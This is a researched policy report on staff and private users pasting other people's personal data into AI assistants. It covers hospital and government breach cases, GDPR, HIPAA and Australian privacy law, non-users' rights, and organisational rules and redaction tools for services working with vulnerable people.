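On 22 October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began mailing letters to patients whose information an employee had uploaded to a public AI tool without approval. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) gives the number of patients, and *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool* (Colon, 2026) also attributes the breach to one employee. The most detailed account, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), comes from a small news site that relays the hospital's statements.

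The spreadsheet covered care between May and September 2026. It may have included patients' names, record numbers, treatment dates, departments, medications and the names of the people treating them, but no Social Security numbers or financial account details. A drug and a department can together reveal a diagnosis, much as the mention of insulin pointed to diabetes in the tests of assistants' memory.

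An internal review found the upload. The hospital directed the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and also asked the company that runs the tool to delete the information. The published account omits the tool's name, the date of discovery, the employee's reason, how much of the information the company kept and whether anyone looked at it. The spreadsheet included care in September, so the employee cannot have uploaded it before then, and the first letters went out at most about seven weeks after the upload.

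In California, Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed in a notice posted on 27 July 2026 that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform on 25 May, during a study approved by an ethics board. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. The notice does not name the platform or give the number of patients. Ethics boards review the uses of data that researchers plan, so the board's approval could not prevent an accidental upload.

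### Motive and what the assistant was asked to do

No evidence in the four main cases suggests malice. The worker in Victoria wanted to save time, and Westhoeve, a lawyer, interprets the Eindhoven case similarly. The authority in New South Wales and the hospital in Baltimore have described what their staff uploaded but not why.

The missing reasons matter because the task determines how much information needs to be uploaded, as with Daniel's spreadsheet. If the contractor in New South Wales wanted ChatGPT to compare applicants or summarise their circumstances, the 2,031 people would also want to know whether its answer had affected any decision about their homes.

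The official notices in New South Wales and the account of the Johns Hopkins breach describe what went into ChatGPT but not what came out of it. This is because they treat the events as data breaches, and a breach notice is meant to tell people what information was exposed. Only the investigators in Victoria examined the assistant's output, where they found the error that could have affected where a child lived.

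### Detection and delay

Each method of detection could miss disclosures. The monitoring in New South Wales caught a large file, but it might well have missed a few typed paragraphs about one applicant. The lawyer in Victoria recognised ChatGPT by its mistakes and style, so a worker who edited the draft carefully could have sent OpenAI just as much information without anyone noticing. Supervision was not a reliable check either, because the team manager had already approved a report that contradicted itself about the doll.

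No person in the records and no AI provider is reported to have discovered any of these uploads. A homeowner in New South Wales could hardly have discovered the upload alone, and providers have no obvious way to tell whether the person pasting a case file has permission. Detection therefore depends almost entirely on the organisation whose staff made the mistake.

The organisations also differed in how quickly they told people. Johns Hopkins took at most about seven weeks, Loma Linda took nine weeks to post its notice, and New South Wales took almost seven months. The gap arose because Johns Hopkins could direct its employee to delete the material, while the New South Wales authority depended on a contractor to hand over the right file and did not know whom to contact without it. Keeping a copy of what went into the assistant speeds up the notices. An organisation that deletes a conversation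 at once, without saving a copy for its investigators, might protect people from the provider but not know exactly whom to warn.

A long delay in telling people about an upload makes a deletion request less useful, because the provider may already have used the conversation for training. By the time the homeowners in New South Wales heard of the upload, this had probably happened, if the contractor's account allowed training at all.

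### Evidence of misuse and the remedies offered

None of these accounts describes anyone misusing the information after it reached a provider. This is somewhat reassuring, particularly in New South Wales, where the authority searched for the data. But an investigator would struggle to connect a scam call in 2027 with a spreadsheet uploaded in 2025, since names and addresses leak from many places. And if a reviewer at an AI company read a patient's record, nobody outside the company would know.

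The family and the carer in Victoria suffered distress, and the court received a misleading account of a child's safety. Like most of the harm on record, neither depended on a criminal obtaining any information.

The organisations mainly offered help against identity theft. Johns Hopkins paid for 12 months of credit monitoring, which warns people when someone may be borrowing in their name. New South Wales encouraged homeowners to check their bank statements, although the spreadsheet contained no bank details. These measures are sensible because a fraudster can use a name, address and date of birth, but they do not help a patient who fears that a relative or an employer will learn which drugs she takes.

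Deletion comes closer to what patients need. Both hospitals asked the company concerned to delete the information, but neither account includes a reply, so patients can't tell whether it was deleted. The New South Wales notices and OVIC's report mention no such request to OpenAI.

### What case reports cannot show

Before a case becomes public, someone has to notice the upload, the organisation has to decide that it is serious enough to report, and a regulator, journalist or official website has to publish it. Most uses of an assistant with other people's information probably go unnoticed, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how many uploads there are. Published cases also overrepresent organisations that check for uploads. Eindhoven learned of its uploads through an analysis, and a city that never did one would have nothing to report.

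The published cases also overrepresent certain kinds of use. Uploading a spreadsheet about thousands of people is easier to detect than pasting a paragraph about one, and more likely to lead to a notice. All four main cases involved public tools or personal accounts, so they provide very little evidence about staff use of an approved assistant under a business contract. They do not cover private life at all, since no law would make Ruth send Owen a breach notice and Nadia's partner will not publish one about what he pastes.

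The growing number of Dutch reports is hard to interpret. Staff are probably uploading more, and employers have probably also learned to recognise an upload as a breach and report it.

Only the Victorian investigation gives figures with a total. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. Some of them will only have tried it, but the logs missed anyone who used a phone or a home computer, and ChatGPT was less than a year old when the period began. The figure of 100 cases out of 796 is a similar proportion, but it counts cases rather than employees and is no better as a general estimate. The department chose that unit because one of its members had used ChatGPT, and the reviewers judged by style, which could make them suspect an ordinary bad report or miss a well-edited one.

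In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 employees for examples of "constructive and safe" uses, to help the department understand what staff were doing. Ten replied, with uses such as translation, study and writing documents. Someone who had pasted in a client's file had good reason not to answer an email from the employer's head of technology, seven months after a colleague's court report had started an investigation. An anonymous survey would have been more likely to reveal such uses.

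## What the law requires for people who were never consulted

The hospitals and agencies in these cases had legal duties to the people in their files. Ruth is a private individual, and privacy law may not apply to her at all. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, so Owen's messages count even if Ruth removes his name but leaves in his job and town.

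### Ruth and the exemption for private life

The GDPR exempts individuals who handle personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives letters and address books as examples and excludes anything connected with a job or business. Without the exemption, the GDPR would apply to someone who emailed a sister about a friend's divorce.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a catechist in a Swedish parish put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that publishing information to an unlimited number of people on the internet was not a private activity, and that the reference to the injury was health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose home had been attacked several times installed a camera that also filmed the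 public footpath and the house opposite. The recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera. The court ruled that filming a public space, even in part, was not purely personal, but that protecting his family and property could still justify it.

Ruth's paste goes to one company and not to the public, so she is probably exempt. If she creates a shared link for her brother, her position becomes much more like Lindqvist's. She would lose the exemption if she were his therapist.

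The exemption probably covers both Nadia and her partner, although contextual integrity led to opposite conclusions about their pastes. He may be breaking other laws, such as those on harassment or getting into her phone. If a court decided the exemption did not cover Nadia, she could rely on the judges' point about self-protection in *Ryneš*.

Some countries also protect confidences between friends through laws other than data protection law. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal upheld an order that stopped a folk singer's former friend from publishing parts of a book about the singer. Unlike a book, a chat with an assistant isn't published, so a court might not consider the disclosure serious enough to act on, and few people would sue a friend over it.

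### What the provider owes Owen

Ruth's exemption does not cover OpenAI. The GDPR's preamble states that the law still applies to companies that supply the means for private activities. On a consumer account, the provider decides how long to store chats and whether to train on them, which makes it a controller of Owen's data.

A controller needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. Ruth's consent does not cover Owen's data, and a contract justifies using a person's data only if that person is a party to it. The provider therefore has to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained the test for AI companies in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must have no less intrusive way of pursuing that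 interest, and the interests of the people described must not outweigh it.

The company should be able to justify storing the thread so that Ruth can continue her conversation. Training on it is harder to justify. The EDPB tells regulators to consider what people can reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether their data was public, whether they have any relationship with the company and whether they know where their data is. All three factors count against training on Owen's messages, which he wrote privately to a friend.

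The GDPR also bans the use of health data, such as information about his medication, unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but legitimate interests is not. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole collection under the ban. A strict reading of this ruling could make it unlawful even to store Ruth's chat.

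The court had been more lenient towards search engines in 2019, when it made their duty depend on requests from the people affected. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne reasoned similarly when it refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts. For people mentioned in other users' posts, it treated the ban as taking effect once they asked for removal. That compromise works for someone who can find a public post and complain about it, but Owen cannot do so because he cannot see Ruth's chat.

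Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, took a firmer position on 4 December 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) deals with agents connected to email and messaging accounts, and notes that people who write to the account holder probably don't know that an agent may read their messages. Several companies that had planned to train on what their agents extracted from such accounts have now committed not to. The DPC considers training on private communications "not compliant with the GDPR".

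This is unusually direct protection for people like Owen, but it has limits. The regulator does not name the companies, and no court has tested the regulator's position. The commitments, as described, cover messages that an agent or similar tool takes from a private messaging service. It is unclear whether they also cover messages a user pastes by hand, although the intrusion on Owen is the same. He could be better protected if Ruth connects her whole mailbox than if she pastes one thread.

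The GDPR also requires a controller that gets personal data about a person from someone else to inform that person, normally within a month. Article 14 lists what to tell them, including who holds the data, for what purpose and where it came from. Exceptions include cases where notice would be impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. OpenAI does not know how to reach Owen, and finding out would require searching Ruth's chat for clues to his identity, so an exception very probably applies. OpenAI would then have to protect him in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice.

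The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public comment, accept that companies collecting text from websites may not have to inform people individually. They cover only scraping, so they at most suggest how regulators might treat text that users paste into an assistant.

### The charity and the child-protection agency

Daniel and Marta are working when they use the assistant, so neither is exempt. The organisation is normally the controller, and it remains responsible for protecting the records even if an employee breaks its rules by using a personal account. A charity can't avoid the law by relying on volunteers either. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about people they visited were not engaged in a purely personal activity, and that their religious community could share responsibility for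 notes it had never seen.

Neither organisation needs the consent of everyone in its files. The agency has a legal task to perform, and the charity can usually rely on legitimate interests when it assesses applications. Using medical notes requires a further justification. A public agency can often point to a law on social care, while a charity may need explicit consent, which is valid only if applicants are free to refuse. Allegations of crime, which are common in child-protection files, can be used only under official control or with specific legal authority.

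Whether the provider is a tool or a recipient depends largely on the contract. Under a processor contract, the provider may use the data only on the organisation's instructions. It must keep the data confidential, get approval before passing it to subcontractors, and delete or return it at the end. Sending the provider a file is then part of the charity's own work. If Daniel uses a consumer account, there is normally no such contract, and a provider that uses the list for its own purposes is a separate controller. In that case the upload is a disclosure to another company, which the charity must justify separately.

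The GDPR allows processing only as much personal data as the purpose requires, so uploading a column of medical notes to find missing addresses would break the rule even under the best business contract.

The applicants gave most of the information themselves, so the charity must tell them when it collects the information who will receive it, at least by category. A line on the application form could do this. Marta's agency got much of its information from the school and the neighbour, so Article 14 applies, but the agency can withhold notice that would seriously impair an investigation. The law doesn't give the people described a veto in either case. It mostly requires organisations to inform them, and much less often requires their permission.

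Daniel's ranking may also give applicants the right to have a person reconsider the decision. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The right would probably apply if the charity's staff simply follow the assistant's ranking.

If an upload causes a data breach, the organisation must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. According to an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, Ireland's regulator found against Maynooth University for delaying notification until an outside expert had finished a report. An agency that learned of an upload to an employee's personal account would be similarly tempted to wait until it had seen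 the file.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Owen has rights over a model trained on Ruth's chat only if the model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of words, not records about people. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model.

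The EDPB rejected this as a general rule five months later. It reasoned that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's internal numbers and that someone may be able to extract it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract their data directly from the model or that their data could appear in answers to queries, intentionally or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

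The standard depends on who can use the model. A hospital might find it easier to defend a model that only its staff can query than one open to the public. The experiment in which a model reproduced patients' notes for someone who knew the details on an appointment reminder suggests that a public model trained that way would fail the standard. Ordinary assistants are harder to judge, because the chance that one pasted file remains in them is small but unknown.

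A regulator could act without Owen first proving on his own that a trace exists. The EDPB expects companies to document why they consider a model anonymous, and it tells regulators to examine how the companies chose their sources, filtered personal data and limited memorization. If the company cannot show that the model is anonymous, the right to erasure applies to the model in principle. The EDPB leaves remedies to regulators and mentions deleting the model as a possibility, but a regulator would be unlikely to order that over forty messages.

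Unlawful training does not always make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model trained unlawfully on messages if the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, though Owen could still complain about the training. If the model does retain personal data, an organisation that adopts it should check whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. This gives a charity choosing an assistant some responsibility for how the provider built it.

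The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) may shift the line between personal and anonymous data. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the guidelines would treat the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on how each could identify people. Under this approach, Ruth's thread without Owen's name might be anonymous for a contractor abroad but still personal for his employer, who could recognise the story.

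### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR. Its member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table compares current law with the details reported in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

| Subject | Present law | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|
| Training on personal data without consent | Companies often rely on legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute this | A new article confirms that they may, with safeguards and a right to object |
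| Health data left over in training data | Banned unless a specific exception applies | Allowed if incidental. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if it cannot, keep it out of answers and away from others |
| Telling the regulator about a breach | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, followed by negotiations between the institutions. In April 2026 the member states opposed a special rule for AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October they had adopted a version of it.

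The Austrian campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the new article would make it lawful almost automatically to use personal data for AI, including old chats and the data of people who have never been customers of an AI company. Cornelißen instead reads the text as still requiring a company that relies on legitimate interests to weigh them against the interests of the people affected. The article's effect depends largely on whether regulators and courts would treat that balance as open or as already decided in the companies' favour.

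Owen is one of the people noyb has in mind. The health-data rule could also replace his right to have the detail about his medication erased from a model with a promise that the assistant will not repeat it.

The member states' text leaves out one proposal that could have hurt him more. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and rejected a change that the EU's data protection supervisor thought would narrow it significantly.

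The breach proposal would shrink the public record of breaches. Pasting a child's file into an AI assistant would probably still count as high risk, but many smaller uploads would not, and regulators would no longer hear about them.

### The United States

American law depends much more on who holds the information. The federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, bind health insurers, most health care providers and the contractors that handle records for them. A hospital may give patients' records to an AI provider only under a business associate agreement, a contract that commits the provider to protect the records. If an employee uploads records to a public tool, the hospital usually has to tell the patients within 60 days of discovering the upload, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

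The same fact can lose this protection when someone else shares it. HIPAA would apply if Owen's clinic uploaded a note that he had stopped taking his medication, but it binds neither Ruth nor the provider when she pastes his message about it into a consumer chatbot. Daniel's charity has a column of medical notes in its spreadsheet, but HIPAA doesn't cover the charity unless it provides health care or works for an organisation that does.

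Professional confidentiality rules fill part of the gap. States must keep abuse records confidential to receive federal child-protection funding, and state laws set the details, so Marta could break the law even if HIPAA doesn't apply. Domestic-violence services that receive certain federal grants may not reveal identifying information about clients without written, time-limited consent, unless a law or court requires it. A refuge worker would probably need Nadia's signed consent before pasting her file into a chatbot.

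Lawyers have a similar duty to ask. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised them to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said that a standard clause in the engagement letter was not enough. But only the client has to agree. If Owen's wife hired a lawyer for the divorce, she could consent to the lawyer entering everything she knew about his illness.

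Private users like Ruth have no general duty of this kind. Most states recognise a claim for publicising someone's private life, but it usually requires disclosure to the public at large, so one chat with an assistant would not qualify.

Many states now let people ask companies to delete their data, but not all of these laws clearly cover data that came from someone else. California's statute, as amended in 2020, gives people a right to delete information that a business collected *from* them. Owen's messages came from Ruth, so a company could argue that he has no right to delete them. Virginia's law also covers data that a company obtained *about* a person, which suits his case much better.

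### Australia

Australia's federal privacy principles cover national agencies, private health services of any size and, in general, other organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. State agencies, such as Victoria's child-protection department, follow state law. Victoria has ten Information Privacy Principles, which cover matters such as collecting, using and securing information and sending it abroad. An agency that collects information about someone from another person must take reasonable steps to let the subject know, unless doing so would seriously threaten somebody's life or health.

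The Victorian regulator found that the department had broken the principles on accuracy and security in the case of the court report that a worker drafted with ChatGPT. The accuracy principle is useful because it covers what an assistant adds to a file as well as what a user discloses to the assistant. The GDPR has a similar principle, while American law on chatbots and confidentiality focuses on disclosure.

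Australia's federal privacy law exempts people dealing with their personal, family or household affairs, much as the GDPR does. But since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, even by a private person. Claimants must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless and that they could reasonably expect privacy. Owen would struggle to show that Ruth's request for advice was a serious enough invasion. Nadia would have a better case if her partner used an assistant to search her private messages for signs that she was leaving.

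### Trying to use the rights

People in an organisation's files have a better chance than Owen of finding out that their information was pasted into an AI assistant. In the EU, they can ask the organisation for a copy of their data and a list of who has received it. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people are normally entitled to the names of recipients, not just categories. If one of Daniel's applicants asked, the charity would have to name the AI provider. It would have a month to reply, and could extend that by two months for a complex request. But the charity can disclose only uploads it knows about, and the applicant would not learn what an employee did on a personal account.

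Owen can make the same request to OpenAI. The company might not be able to tell that he is the "Owen" in Ruth's chat, and the GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone. He could help by supplying a passage from his own messages, though this gives OpenAI more information about him. The company must also protect Ruth's privacy, so it has reason not to send him her questions or the assistant's advice to her. A careful provider might return his forty messages but withhold the guess that he has bipolar disorder. That guess is personal data about him, and it is the part he would most want to see.

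Erasure is easier to justify than to carry out. If Owen objects to the use of his data, the provider must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. If it agrees to erase the data, it still has to find every copy. Christakis found that safety scores attached to conversations may persist for seven years. The quickest remedy is for Ruth to delete the chat, which requires no legal argument.

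If the provider refuses, Owen can complain to the regulator in his own country, which will often pass the case to Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how Irish officials supervise AI products largely through voluntary talks with companies, separate from formal inquiries, and aim to influence products before launch. These talks can protect many people at once, as the December commitments did, but they do not produce a ruling that someone like Owen could use in his own case.

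An individual complaint also joins a long queue. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases of all kinds in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734.

Owen could also go to court. European judges have accepted that a well-founded fear of personal data being misused can count as damage, even without financial loss. Patients in the United States cannot sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to the federal health department, normally within 180 days. Some sue under state law. In Victoria, Australia, a person whose complaint to the regulator fails can take it to a tribunal, which can award up to A$100,000.

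Third parties have sometimes won data protection cases. The *Ryneš* judgment arose from a challenge by a man the camera had recorded, and the Czech regulator found in his favour. Regulators have also pressed AI companies on behalf of people who do not use their products. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI, as a condition of ChatGPT's return to the country, to let non-users object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or erased.

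Complaints by people whom an assistant has described have mostly concerned false statements. In 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused his request to correct it. In 2025 noyb acted for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered two of his sons. Neither complaint arose because someone else had pasted the man's information into a chatbot. The users who sued Scatter Lab had submitted their own conversations, and the Victorian investigation began with a report from the department.

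Courts and regulators may not yet have ruled on a complaint by a person whose information someone else pasted into an assistant. If a friend or caseworker admits to pasting the information, the person might have to accuse them in order to complain.

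## What organisations serving vulnerable people should do, and whether the safeguards work

People cannot complain if they never hear that someone pasted their information into an AI assistant, so the organisation that holds their files has to protect them beforehand. That duty is heavier when people have little choice about giving their information. A shop's customer can refuse to give a date of birth and buy elsewhere, but a boy in foster care cannot stop the state from keeping a file on him, and a refugee who refuses to register may go without food. Benefit claimants and patients describe their illnesses in detail because a payment or a treatment depends on it.

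Consent protects these people very little, because they often have to give it to get help. Few of Daniel's applicants could judge what an AI provider might do with their medical notes, and a child in care may be too young to understand what they are being asked.

Exposure can also do vulnerable people more damage. If Nadia moved to a refuge, a leaked case note could reveal her location to her partner. In *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN bodies and other aid organisations, defines data as sensitive if disclosing it without authorisation is likely to harm anyone, including people other than its source. Under this definition, the same facts can be harmless in one crisis and dangerous in another. Even data without names can be sensitive. If a table shows that forty families from a persecuted minority live in one block of a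 camp, an attacker could use it to target them without knowing their names.

### What the guidance requires

The IASC guidance covers the data, personal or not, that aid organisations use in responding to a crisis, but not back-office records such as staff files. Its principles apply readily to assistants. Aid organisations should use only the data they need for a defined purpose, keep sensitive data confidential and set a date for destroying it. They should tell people how they use personal data and let them object. If two principles conflict, organisations should interpret them in the way that most benefits affected people. The guidance is not a compliance standard, but the groups that coordinate aid in each crisis are expected to promote and monitor its use. Aid workers used it in at least twenty crises in its first two years. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, sets a minimum standard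 for its own work. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, that standard also covers data that other aid organisations manage in activities OCHA coordinates, such as surveys of people's needs.

Humanitarian bodies differ most over consent. The IASC treats it as one of several equally valid legal grounds. The Red Cross handbook on data protection encourages aid organisations to use other grounds when people have no real choice or cannot follow what a new technology does with their data. Both conditions often apply when organisations use AI assistants. An organisation that relies on another ground, such as protecting someone's life or health, should still explain what it is doing. The handbook's chapter *Basic principles of data protection* allows aid workers to postpone individual explanations if giving them first would seriously delay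 the aid.

UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, takes a much stricter line on data about survivors of abuse. Its *A Survivor Centered Approach to Monitoring GBV Response Programming* (2024) treats sharing this data for any purpose without informed consent as a violation of the field's guiding principles, and allows staff to share identifiable case information only as part of a referral. Both positions make sense for the work they cover. A team feeding ten thousand people cannot first ask each of them privately for consent, whereas a counsellor works with one survivor at a time, and letting her decide who hears her story is part of the help. Pasting her file into an assistant to improve the wording is hardly a referral, so UNFPA's rule might forbid it even if she has signed a consent form.

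Professional codes are closer to Marta's daily work. The National Association of Social Workers in the United States expects its members to disclose no more confidential information than a purpose requires. When they consult someone about a case, they should not identify the client unless the client agrees or the need is compelling. American lawyers may discuss a case as a hypothetical with an outsider if there is no reasonable likelihood of the listener working out who the client is. Deleting the client's name does not always meet that test.

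Privacy regulators have begun to apply general rules to assistants. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that entering personal information into a public tool may breach Victoria's principles on use, disclosure, security and sending information abroad. OVIC also treats personal information that the assistant generates as newly collected. If an assistant suggested that a mother was depressed, Marta's agency would have the same duty to ensure that the suggestion was accurate as it has for other information it collects about her.

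Some organisations have written rules for particular tools. The *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) gave United Nations staff one approved chatbot. The Food Security Cluster's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in IM* covers information managers in the network, which coordinates food aid. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* summarises the rules of a department that handles fewer case files but is just as cautious. The table compares these rules with the order that the Victorian regulator issued after the child-protection case.

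| Rules for | Assistants that staff may use | Information about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations staff | Microsoft Copilot Chat on a work account, plus paid Copilot products where an office buys them | Staff may enter "confidential" data in Copilot Chat but not "strictly confidential" data |
| Food Security Cluster information managers | UN-approved tools only | Staff may not upload any data about beneficiaries |
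| Australian Finance Department staff (Digital Watch) | Public tools for non-sensitive material, and Copilot with limits | Staff may not enter personal information in public tools, Copilot Chat or Copilot's web mode |
| Victorian child-protection staff, under OVIC's order | None of the 15 tools named in the order, which include Microsoft 365 Copilot | Staff may not enter any |

The UN assures its staff that chats and files in Copilot Chat stay inside its own computing environment and that Microsoft does not train on them, but the Finance Department bars personal information from the same product. The department may doubt these protections, or it may want a simple rule that holds even when a tool sends part of a question to a search engine.

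The UN's categories also protect its own secrets better than other people's. Its 2007 classification rules reserve "strictly confidential" for material whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to the organisation's work. A refugee's medical record might do the UN little damage and so fall into the lower category, which staff may enter into an assistant. The Food Security Cluster's ban on entering beneficiary data has no such gap. Information managers lose little under the ban, because they can still use an assistant to tidy partners' names, fix formulas or draft reminders. The cluster also bars staff from using AI to make operational decisions, which would rule out Daniel's ranking of applicants by urgency.

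### Banning assistants or supplying one

One argument for a ban is that general advice achieved little in Victoria. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the department already had a policy on acceptable use of technology and online lessons on privacy. The regulator did not think these could teach staff how to use an entirely new kind of tool. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *GenAI in the workplace* reports that the regulator expected specific rules and training, and technical controls on access. A ban is also easy to remember, and it does not depend on trusting a provider's promises.

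The argument for organisations supplying an AI assistant is that their staff already use one. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", because it promises efficiency to organisations that must help more people with less money. The Initiative argues that aid organisations can no longer choose whether their staff use AI, only which systems they use.

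The best figures on AI use in aid work come from *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), a report by Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space on a January 2026 survey of 1,729 people in more than 120 countries. Three-quarters of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and 65% felt that AI had made their work more efficient, up from 47% in mid-2025. They mostly used it for writing, research, summarising and translation, which take up time that caseworkers could spend visiting families. But respondents chose to take part, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, and feeling more efficient is weak evidence of helping more people.

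Evidence from other public-interest work has the same weakness. About 90% of participants in Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim's field study of American legal aid professionals reported being more productive with AI tools. In a British government trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft 365 Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no solid evidence that time savings had raised productivity. AI tools could still plausibly ease workloads. If a report takes Marta an hour less to write, she can spend that hour on another family, provided she doesn't need it to check what the assistant wrote.

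Staff often break the rules. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. The contractor in New South Wales and many of the employees behind the breaches reported to the Dutch regulator also acted against policy. Managers may not notice. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the Victorian department told the regulator that use of generative AI was "not prolific", although its own logs showed that almost 13% of its employees had opened ChatGPT.

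In the January 2026 survey of aid workers, 45% of respondents said their organisation had no AI policy and only 23% said it had a formal one. Local organisations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily, were the least likely to have a policy, at 13%. Even among UN agencies, the figure was only 39%. Some of those agencies may have had no policy, while others may have had one their staff did not know about.

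None of these surveys compares similar workplaces with and without a ban, so they cannot show how much pasting a ban prevents. They do suggest that when a ban is the only measure, a good deal of use continues unseen on phones and personal accounts. Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) lists this unsanctioned use in its glossary as "shadow AI". Approving a tool also carries a risk, because staff who trust it may paste more. In Nezhad and colleagues' student experiment with a warning panel, one participant switched off training and memory and then stopped removing personal details, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise.

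The most defensible policy is to block public assistants on work devices and supply an approved one for ordinary writing, while keeping identifiable case files out of it until the organisation has assessed that particular use. For survivors' records or the location of a refuge, a complete ban is reasonable because the time saved is small compared with the harm a leak could cause. The Victorian order expired on 5 November 2026, so unless the regulator has extended it, the department must now set its own policy.

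### Warnings and redaction before sending

A tool can warn staff before personal details leave the computer, or remove the details automatically. The students' panel ran inside the browser, so it could find names, addresses and identity numbers without sending the text anywhere.

The panel made most of the students more careful, but some misunderstood redaction. One student copied an insurance document from just below the policyholder's name and commented, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." Another asked the chatbot to replace everyone's name, but the provider would already have had the names by then. The panel's option to insert false details gave every person the same name, so the chatbot could no longer tell people apart, and several students avoided the option for that reason. In a child-protection report, that confusion could lead to one parent's conduct being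 recorded as the other's.

Automatic tools do well on the details they look for. Casper is a browser extension that runs on the user's own device. In a test on 4,000 artificial prompts, its developers reported 98.5% accuracy in filtering out personal identifiers and about 90% in recognising sensitive topics. Isabella Wiest and colleagues (2025) used 250 real clinical letters in German to test a language model that hospitals can run on their own computers. It removed roughly 99% of the characters carrying identifying information and wrongly removed a few percent of the rest.

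Even at a rate of 99%, a tool may miss details in the hundreds of pages a caseworker may send, and one remaining surname can be enough to identify someone. Clinical letters also follow a standard layout, which makes names and dates easier to find than they are in Ruth's messages. The study of publicly shared chats found that a language model can miss many private details in ordinary conversations. Even a perfect score would mean only that the tool had removed every item on its list, which may not cover every detail that could identify someone.

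### A case note with the names removed

Suppose Marta has a second case, in a town of 18,000 people, and deletes every name from her note before pasting it: "Mother works nights at the hospital. Twin boys, 7, one uses a wheelchair. School nurse phoned on 9 March about bruising on the other twin's arm. Neighbour above the bakery heard shouting the evening before."

A town that size has about 200 seven-year-olds. Roughly three children in a hundred are twins, which leaves about six children, or three pairs. About a third of twin pairs are both boys, which leaves one pair. The wheelchair is enough to confirm the family, even without the mother's job, the date or the bakery. Any parent at the school who read the note would recognise the family and learn that someone suspects the mother of hurting her son. If the mother read it, she would know which neighbour had reported her.

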